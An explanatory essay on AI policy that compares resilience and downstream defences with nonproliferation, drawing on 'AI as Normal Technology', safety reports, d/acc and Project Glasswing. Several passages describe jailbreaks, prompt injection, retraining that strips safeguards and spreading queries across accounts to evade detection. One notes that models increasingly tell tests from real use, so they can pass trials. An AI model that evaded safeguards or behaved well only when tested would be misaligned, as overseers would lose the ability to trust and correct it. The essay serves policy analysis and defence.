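# Societal resilience as a policy response to AI: the agenda of "AI as Normal Technology"

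## The normal-technology view and the idea of resilience

In AI policy, societal resilience is the capacity of a society to make harm from shocks less likely and less severe. Governments, companies and public institutions build it before harm occurs by repairing software, screening orders for dangerous materials, keeping backup systems ready and collecting reports of accidents. Governments can also act closer to the source of the risk by limiting how many actors obtain powerful AI. This approach, which includes licences, export controls and bans on publishing models, is usually called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy. One of the main disputes in the field is how much weight to give each approach.

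The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue firmly for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people.

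Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool under human control. They predict that people will keep that control for the foreseeable future, and that the large economic and social effects will take decades. They recommend that governments treat AI as a tool and avoid drastic intervention. A reader can accept one part and reject another. Plenty of people would agree that the chatbots of 2025 were tools but doubt that AI will still be a tool in ten years. The prescription depends heavily on the prediction, which Narayanan and Kapoor offer as the median outcome, without probabilities and without covering military AI. They also concede that if AI did become a superintelligence, nonproliferation would look appealing and possibly necessary, because governments could monitor a handful of developers.

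### From invention to use

The prediction of slow effects depends on distinguishing four things that people tend to confuse. Narayanan and Kapoor define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation as the making of products and applications with those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan gives an example in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

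"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical case, the electric factory, from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station, the effects of electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified saw no substantial gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave them more autonomy. They had to learn how to do this by experiment, industry by industry.

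Unlike a dynamo, a new AI product can reach a billion devices in a day, and some early figures suggest a faster spread. By August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of those adults used it rarely, so that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer. These figures are now old. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so the rapid progress since 2025 does not refute it. Evidence that hospitals, banks and factories were reorganising around AI within a year or two would count against it much more.

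This argument is weaker when applied to deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to redesign a factory to use a new capability. This is easy to miss because writers on AI policy use "diffusion" in two ways. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the stage at which a capability becomes available to users. Narayanan and Kapoor mean actual use, and insist on the difference. A capability can become available to almost anyone within months and still take decades to change how most firms work. Slow diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense is therefore reassuring about sudden mass unemployment, but much less reassuring about a small group with bad intentions.

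How quickly a capability becomes available depends largely on how developers release their models. If a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) is closed, people can use it only through its developer, who can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team with the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

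Wider availability helps defenders as well as attackers. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more from a given capability in a given domain. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders usually gain more in this domain, because they can search their own systems and fix what they find before anyone attacks. Google, for instance, has built language models into the tools it uses to test open-source software. The balance may differ in other domains, and a government can shift it by paying for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to put protections at the point where an attack would land, such as an email filter or a DNA supplier, rather than inside the model.

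### Four ways to govern a new technology

The word "resilience" was in use long before it was applied to AI. Renn (2018), in *Inclusive Resilience*, traces it to ecological research, particularly C. S. Holling's 1973 work, where it referred to the ability of ecosystems to withstand stress. Disaster planners took it up seriously after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University, then applied it to new technologies. In *Resilience*, they compared it with three older approaches and gave an example of where each fits best.

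| Approach | When it takes effect | Default towards the technology | Example from Marchant and Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | An accident with a self-driving car |
| Resilience | After harm, with preparation in advance | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

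A regulator who uses risk analysis estimates the danger from the available science and reduces it to an acceptable or cost-effective level. This works tolerably well for chemicals, which laboratories can test on cells and animals. Even then, the estimate depends on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans that differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. A sensible estimate may be impossible for a technology with many uses that nobody has thought of yet.

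The precautionary principle is to hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens complain that the principle's supporters have mostly declined to say how much uncertainty should trigger it, or what evidence would lift the ban. They also object that it ignores the harm of going without the technology, which could be large for a new medicine.

Liability lets courts make those who cause harm compensate the people they injure. It responds to injuries that have actually occurred, and it gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. But a claimant has to prove who caused what, and the company may be bankrupt by then. Asbestos is their example of how badly this can go. It made hundreds of thousands of workers ill, and no award could make up for that.

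Marchant and Stevens describe resilience as letting a technology go ahead while people watch for problems and stand ready to limit them. They borrow from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the idea that societies discover safety by trial and error. Some of their tools are procedures, such as reviewing rules periodically, monitoring products already on the market, and using several overlapping regulators instead of one. Others are prepared in advance, such as stockpiles, redundant systems, insurance, powers of recall, and "kill switches" that disable a technology.

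Narayanan and Kapoor adopt this scheme and its conclusions about AI, including that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. Elsewhere in the essay, they question estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor consider liability more suitable, though uncertainty about causes weakens it and it may discourage development.

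The verdict depends on a judgement of fact, however. In 2017 Marchant and Stevens called the danger of a destructive superintelligence diffuse and distant, and saw it as no reason to forgo the benefits of AI. They consider the case for precaution much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the flu virus where they do in their table. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten irreversible catastrophe within a few years can accept their entire scheme and move AI next to the virus. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against the intent of its developer or user, is a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to settle the question. That uncertainty is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not show that the risk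 is small.

A more practical difficulty is that recalls and kill switches work only if someone still controls the product. The developer of a closed model keeps that control, but nobody has it once an open-weight model is released. The useful preparations then come from others, such as software firms, hospitals, DNA suppliers and election offices.

### Adaptation, resilience and recovery

Bernardi and colleagues use a separate term, adaptation, for such preparations. They define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of availability, without changing the capability itself. They compare it with climate policy, which can cut emissions or adjust society to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adjustment.

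They sort adaptations by where each one breaks the chain from AI use to final damage. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make staff contact details hard to find, so that the attempt takes more effort (avoidance). It can train employees to spot the emails and give few of them access to sensitive files, so that the attempt fails (defence). It can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is less useful to the thief (remedy).

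Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as the capacity to keep producing adaptations by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, measuring whether it worked and starting again. An email filter is one adaptation, and a company is resilient if it notices a new kind of fraud in its first week and changes the filter in the second. They think staged release of frontier models helps because it gives defenders more time, an interval that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They intend all this to complement controls on models.

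Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" a little differently, to include measures that make harm less likely once a shock has occurred as well as measures that make it less severe. The theft of a closed model's weights, for example, is a shock, but whether it causes harm depends on how well potential targets are defended. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds capacity through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third consists of specific defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" policies, meaning that they help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth, which includes open model releases and competition among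 regulators, helps if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

All of these authors see recovery as part of resilience, but none equates resilience with putting everything back as it was. When a storm hits a local power network, for example, Marchant and Stevens would ask how many households lose electricity and how fast the company restores it. But they want to preserve a system's core values and functions, and expect its form to change. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier research on disasters and communities to distinguish three capacities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to absorb a shock and recover, adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for the next shock, and transformative capacity is the ability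 to change the system itself for the better. These can conflict. If criminals learn to clone customers' voices, a bank can cope by refunding the victims and carrying on, or it can change the system by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity.

Resilience is such a broad idea that it is hard to measure. When Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia, they found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the screening of orders for chemical and biological materials. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Marchant and Stevens themselves quote a *New York Times* writer who called the word "conveniently vacant". A government that promises resilience commits itself to little unless it names the harm, the defence and the people the defence covers.

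### The restatement of November 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded a non-profit research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Its name is STABL, for Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, state four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology with the potential for broad benefits.
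- The speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities does.
- Institutions give stability in a turbulent period, and they also need serious reform.
- Society needs a broad portfolio of defences, of which aligning the models is only one part. Resilience is the most neglected part and must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks outside the technology. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies belong there. Kapoor and colleagues also include some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main route to safety. At the bottom right are people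 who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit them. STABL claims the top right, where people take both seriously. In medicine, people at the top left expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and people at the bottom right reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years and ask how to make them faster.

The chart is a little unfair to advocates of a slowdown, who could want one precisely because institutions change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

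Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their emphasis since 2025. In the essay, they called superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, and expected AI to take over AI research only gradually. They now say they take recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their agenda. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by frontier AI agents.

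Resilience had by then gained support well outside STABL. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gave it a critical role, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made it a fourth pillar of safety research, while keeping risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment as the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further in 2025, when they urged policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

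## The case for placing defences downstream of AI models

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience as a response to AI. They would put the main protections against misuse downstream, where an attack would land, because a model can have only limited information about the person using it. They prefer this to restricting who may have the model because of how they think a government should act when experts disagree about the danger.

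### The argument from context

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome this training, which has reduced harmful and biased output and puts off casual wrongdoers, but they do not think it can be the main defence against misuse. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Whether a capability does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks that context.
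3. A safeguard inside the model will therefore either block many legitimate uses or miss people who hide what they are doing.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to sit somewhere else.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. An attacker who wants to get into a large company scans social media, picks out employees who have posted personal details, has a model write a message to each of them, and then uses the stolen passwords. Marketing departments also want persuasive, personalised emails. The attacker's own program makes these emails part of a crime by passing the results of one step to the next, and the model has no access to that program.

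A developer could try to supply the missing context, for instance by letting the model read a user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that a program should get access only to what its task requires. A model with access to everyone's private data would give thieves a new way to reach that data.

The second step of the argument is strong for capabilities that many people need and weaker for the rarely needed ones that people fear most. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the tasks in the phishing attack is malicious in itself, but the last one is breaking into other people's accounts with stolen passwords, which few honest customers need help with. Millions of people need a persuasive email, but hardly anyone outside a specialist laboratory needs instructions for making a virus spread more easily.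 A company could therefore refuse nearly everyone who asked for such instructions, or check the identity of the few who had a good reason, at fairly low cost.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, further complicate the case for downstream defences. An attacker who gives one agent the whole job also gives it context that could reveal the job's purpose. The attacker can avoid this by splitting up the job or lying about its purpose, but then has to do more of the work.

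The fourth step needs separate support, because even if a model cannot tell marketing from phishing, it does not follow that other defences can. Narayanan and Kapoor cite email filters, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training, which have improved over decades of attacks by humans. An email filter also has information that the model lacks, such as where a message came from and where its links lead.

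But a filter protects only the people who have one. The developer of a closed model can change it once and affect every user, whereas thousands of banks, clinics and charities each have to buy and maintain their own defences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that each organisation has a reason to spend too little on resilience because its benefits spread so widely. The context argument shows where the useful information is, but the people there may lack the money or skill to use it.

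### A phishing attack from start to finish

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The initial harm is the first success in the attacker's plan, and the impact is the further damage that follows. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post that accompanies their paper, applies these stages to criminals who automate convincing emails for financial scams. The table shows all five stages of such a scam.

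| Stage | In the scam | Possible response | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model to refuse suspicious requests | Change to the capability |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to criminals | Offer it only through the company's own service and cut off abusers | Change to its availability |
| Use | Criminals send the emails | Enforce fraud law visibly and get better at detecting misuse | Avoidance |
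| Initial harm | Customers give away their passwords | Improve spam filters and warn the public | Defence |
| Impact | Criminals empty the accounts | Pay insurance or compensation | Remedy |

Bernardi and colleagues take two forms of avoidance from military strategy. A government can deny attackers something they need, or it can threaten to punish them. The threat does little to deter a gang in a country that will not prosecute. Compensation moves the loss from the customer to the bank or insurer without reducing the number of attacks. It works as a remedy here because what the customer lost was money, which can be replaced.

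British financial authorities have already asked firms for measures of this kind. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a joint statement of May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that frontier models could already do more in cyberattacks than a skilled human, faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They called on firms to get better at repairing weaknesses in their systems, overseeing their suppliers and recovering from attacks, but they introduced no new rules.

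The blog post offers road safety as evidence that adaptation can succeed. Road deaths began to fall from around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, awareness campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed, but so did seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which manufacturers build into the car. The example therefore supports combining several kinds of measures, including changes to the product itself. It also shows that many people can die before a society adapts.

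### Deciding when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep disagreeing about whether to fear superintelligence, because evidence is unlikely to settle the question. They doubt that governments can compromise between the two views, since a measure that reduces the risks one side fears may increase those that concern the other. They think controlling a superintelligence would require a few people to hold power over AI, while protecting society from terrorists, or from companies that use AI to exploit people, would require spreading that power widely.

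A government might instead multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the probabilities, and they also object that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost by restricting AI or be sure whether a restriction would make catastrophe more or less likely. The totals also depend on moral views. Someone who counts every person who might ever live will treat extinction as a loss that outweighs everything else.

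Narayanan and Kapoor propose two rules instead. Robustness means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding limits on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. This second rule comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat requiring a licence to build a model differently from giving a grant to build defences, since only the licence requirement takes away a freedom. They saw the same principle in the opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024. Some opponents were companies with an interest in the outcome, but others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority based on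 unconvincing arguments.

A grant to repair hospital software easily passes both tests, robustness and value pluralism. The tests are much less help with disputed policies. If AI proves more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, publishing a powerful model will have done irreversible harm, so encouraging publication is not robust. Restriction is not robust either if, as they argue, it concentrates the market and leaves society exposed when a model leaks. Value pluralism is also little help. The liberal principle covers only what the state imposes, though people who have to live with the consequences of a release could reasonably reject those too.

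Governments that refuse to state probabilities still have to judge how likely things are. A government with a fixed budget has to choose between backup generators for hospitals and research on misaligned AI, and its choice will reflect some view of the odds, even if no official writes down a number.

### Four groups of measures

The table sets Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups of resilience measures against the two futures that people disagree about.

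| Group | Examples | If AI is normal technology | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of democracy | Support for a free press and for fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Capacity to respond | Research funding, AI literacy, international cooperation, technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, help for software developers to adopt AI | Helps | Helps |
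| Openness and competition | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several competing regulators | Helps | May make control harder |

The three "no regret" groups would have value even if AI turned out to be a disappointment. Societies face shocks from many other sources, so a country would still gain something from strengthening its press or its labour market. Better technical advice would help a government notice if it had overestimated or underestimated AI.

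The label refers to uncertainty about the future of AI, and does not mean that the measures are free or effective. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Some could backfire. For example, a system that lets a government analyse huge amounts of data in a crisis can also help it watch its citizens.

Governments and companies have also spent little on resilience by the standards of the AI industry. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting societal systems, from a total budget of £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion across several causes, only one of which is technical work on AI resilience.

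The fourth group of measures is not no-regret, because it spreads control over AI among more people. This helps if the main danger is a few powerful companies, but is a serious drawback if the main danger is an AI system that only concentrated control could contain. Narayanan and Kapoor advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, which suits some of these measures better than others. A government can merge two competing regulators or end a scheme that gives defenders access to a closed model, but it cannot recall a published model. A cautious government could therefore adopt most of the fourth group and still hold back on open releases.

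### How brittle safeguards were by 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that training models to refuse misuse had proved extremely brittle, and that this probably could not be fixed. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 supports a weaker claim.

Developers had made progress against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Many leading models resisted most familiar jailbreaks, such as putting the request in Morse code or in a language rare in the training data. Companies increasingly added filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Developers also reported falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. But attackers given ten attempts still succeeded fairly often against major models released up to August 2025, and one project collected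 more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public.

Making a model harder to trick does not solve the problem of missing context. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to start a car without the key and asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch. A mechanic might ask either question, so answering does not show that the model is easy to trick, and training it to refuse more often would only make it less useful to mechanics.

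However, a developer may have context that its model lacks. A company that runs a closed model can compare a customer's conversations and close the account if together they indicate criminal activity. This weakens the argument that safeguards at the source must fail for lack of context. In practice, though, some misuse is hard to detect, an attacker can spread questions over several accounts or several companies' models, and strict enforcement can shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

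For open-weight models, the most promising method is to remove dangerous material before training. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found this ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. OpenAI used some of the newer protective methods on its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its threshold for high capability. But other researchers have shown that attackers can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Removing material also works better for a broad field of knowledge than for one narrow behaviour, so it brings back the dilemma in the third step of the context argument. A model that never learned virology is less useful to terrorists, but, as Bernardi and colleagues noted about such restrictions, it is also less useful to students and scientists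 trying to fight disease.

So "brittle" had become too strong a description of the best closed models when ordinary users tested them, though it still fit those models under determined attack and most models whose weights anyone could download.

### When one success is enough

Phishing is an example that favours the downstream view, because most failures are small, victims can often recover their money, and defenders can learn from every email that gets through. An engineered pandemic has none of these features.

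Suppose that downstream defences stop 99% of attempts to release a dangerous pathogen, a rate that would be excellent for an email filter. If there were 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing that probability to 1% would require defences that let through only about one attempt in 10,000. If safeguards in AI models deterred or stopped half of the attackers before they reached those defences, leaving 50 attempts, the probability would fall from 63% to about 39%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. But a mediocre safeguard inside the model can still be well worth having, even when downstream defences are good, if the harm is enormous.

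Remedies are also weakest in biosecurity. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that using AI to design and release a bioweapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. If so, defenders have to rely much more on avoidance, by denying attackers what they need.

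Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments restrict dangerous materials and equipment, and stop would-be attackers when they try to buy them. *Small models, big threats* suggests that officials identify the raw materials and datasets that various attacks would require and safeguard them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems that escape human control, since many scenarios of AI takeover also depend on engineered pathogens or other advanced technology. It recommends monitoring the equipment that could produce them, though it says it is unclear whether any of the recent bills on biological risk have enough political support to become law.

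All of these proposals limit who can obtain something dangerous, so they are a kind of nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models. The distinction is reasonable, because physical goods pass through suppliers and nobody can copy them for free. But the disagreement is then partly about which restriction will hold, and the case for downstream defences would be weaker if AI helped attackers get round the suppliers.

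Narayanan and Kapoor also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that defences against it are overdue in any case. The claim about defences is easy to accept, but the comparison with the internet holds only if models add little to what a search engine provides. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This does not show that the models would help, but it is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that they would not.

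The context argument barely applies to misalignment, where there may be no malicious user whose purpose the model fails to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor still place the primary defence downstream. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to keep financial controls and safety rules around its decisions. But Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its trial period, and outside controls would then have to catch what the trial had missed. Work on the model's aims addresses this problem more directly than an email filter or a DNA supplier can.

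### Three strengths of the claim

Many people agree that society needs defences outside the model, but they mean different things by this. Narayanan and Kapoor take the most ambitious position. They want policy to centre on resilience, regard safeguards in the model as secondary, and urge governments to reject nonproliferation.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on capability, which they think are still useful but will become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. By one estimate they cite, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 researchers had counted 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually reach small firms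 and perhaps private citizens. Restricting the rule to the most capable models of the day might keep it practical for longer, but society would have to adapt to the rest.

Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one layer of "defence in depth", the use of many imperfect protections so that no single failure is catastrophic. For a biological attack, they list screening of DNA orders to resist it, contact tracing to absorb it, stockpiles of medicine to recover, and stronger international rules to adapt. These add to safeguards in the model and risk management by the developer. Bengio and colleagues do not rank the layers, and their report makes no policy recommendations.

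For an email filter or a backup generator, the three positions lead to the same decision. They differ when a downstream defence could replace a limit on the model, as when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that might help a novice make a dangerous virus. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach favours publishing the weights, with caution, and relying on controls over materials. Bernardi and colleagues think that adaptation makes openness tolerable, and that without it the main way to avoid unacceptable harm is to restrict release. They would probably have the developer give access in stages while defences improved. Bengio and colleagues describe a test of marginal risk, which measures how much danger the release adds to what already exists, but they warn that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

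The most ambitious version of the case for downstream defences is well supported where legitimate demand for a capability is high and failures do little harm, as with persuasive email. It also fits capabilities that open-weight models already have, since limits on the model come too late for those. Where a capability could cause an irreversible disaster and only a few closed models have it, the version from Bernardi and colleagues is stronger, because it keeps safeguards on the model for as long as they work.

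Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards a mixed approach. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues said they expected highly capable models to remain widely available and therefore wanted to reduce risk by means "beyond" alignment and nonproliferation, a wording that leaves room for both. Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI that improves itself, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference that July. Governments would need to recognise such a discontinuity early, because some of the measures it would call for cannot wait until it has happened.

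### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a related programme in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He named it d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy, among other things. Buterin accepts that technology has mostly been good for people, but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He wants to accelerate technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, especially those that do not require everyone to trust a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow the spread of disease, more secure software, and systems that let social media users add corrections to misleading posts.

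Bernardi and colleagues draw on the essay when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and give people access to them. They see an opportunity in the lag between the best models and the widely available ones. If defenders had the better models first, they could find and repair flaws before attackers with weaker models exploited them.

Buterin, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrusts concentrated power and prefers protections that many people can hold. He puts more faith in new inventions, while they give more attention to institutions such as the press, regulators and labour markets. His approach also requires predicting which inventions will favour defenders, which can be hard. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders.

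They differ more sharply over superintelligence, which Buterin takes seriously as a threat to human survival. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor would count such controls as nonproliferation, while Buterin considers them compatible with building defences as fast as possible.

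## Project Glasswing and the repair of software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including some of the world's largest software users, access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not release it to the public. It gave these organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable, the kind of head start that Bernardi and colleagues had recommended.

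Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it and donated $4 million to open-source groups. Large companies depend on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, but volunteers maintain much of it.

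About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined the project in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water and healthcare organisations, few of which had been in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the newcomers could affect more than 100 million people.

### What the partners found

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The people who maintain the software have since fixed both flaws.

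Anthropic published an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

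Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to update. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high number. The evidence from open-source software is better, because Anthropic paid six security firms to review findings there. Reviewers had examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity, and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

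### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make software do something it should not.

To measure how well models exploit software flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI thinks they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy for both models that the scores could hardly differ.

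The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws also rose sharply, so older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The software library curl is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

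Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this first ability were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A security executive at Cisco, one of the partners, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), adding that the model scans large amounts of code much faster. These advantages matter because checking reports takes up much of a maintainer's time.

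If older models were already good at finding flaws, organisations outside Glasswing could have started repairs without waiting for Mythos Preview. The jump in the ability to exploit flaws is more worrying for them. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### From discovery to installation

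A flaw stops being dangerous only after several people have done their part:

1. **Discovery.** A person or a model finds what looks like a flaw.
2. **Triage.** Someone reproduces it, confirms that it is real and judges its severity.
3. **Disclosure.** The finder reports it privately to the maintainer.
4. **Patch.** The maintainer writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software puts the fix on their own machines.

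By convention, people who find a software flaw publish its details 90 days after discovering it or, if the maintainer releases a patch sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

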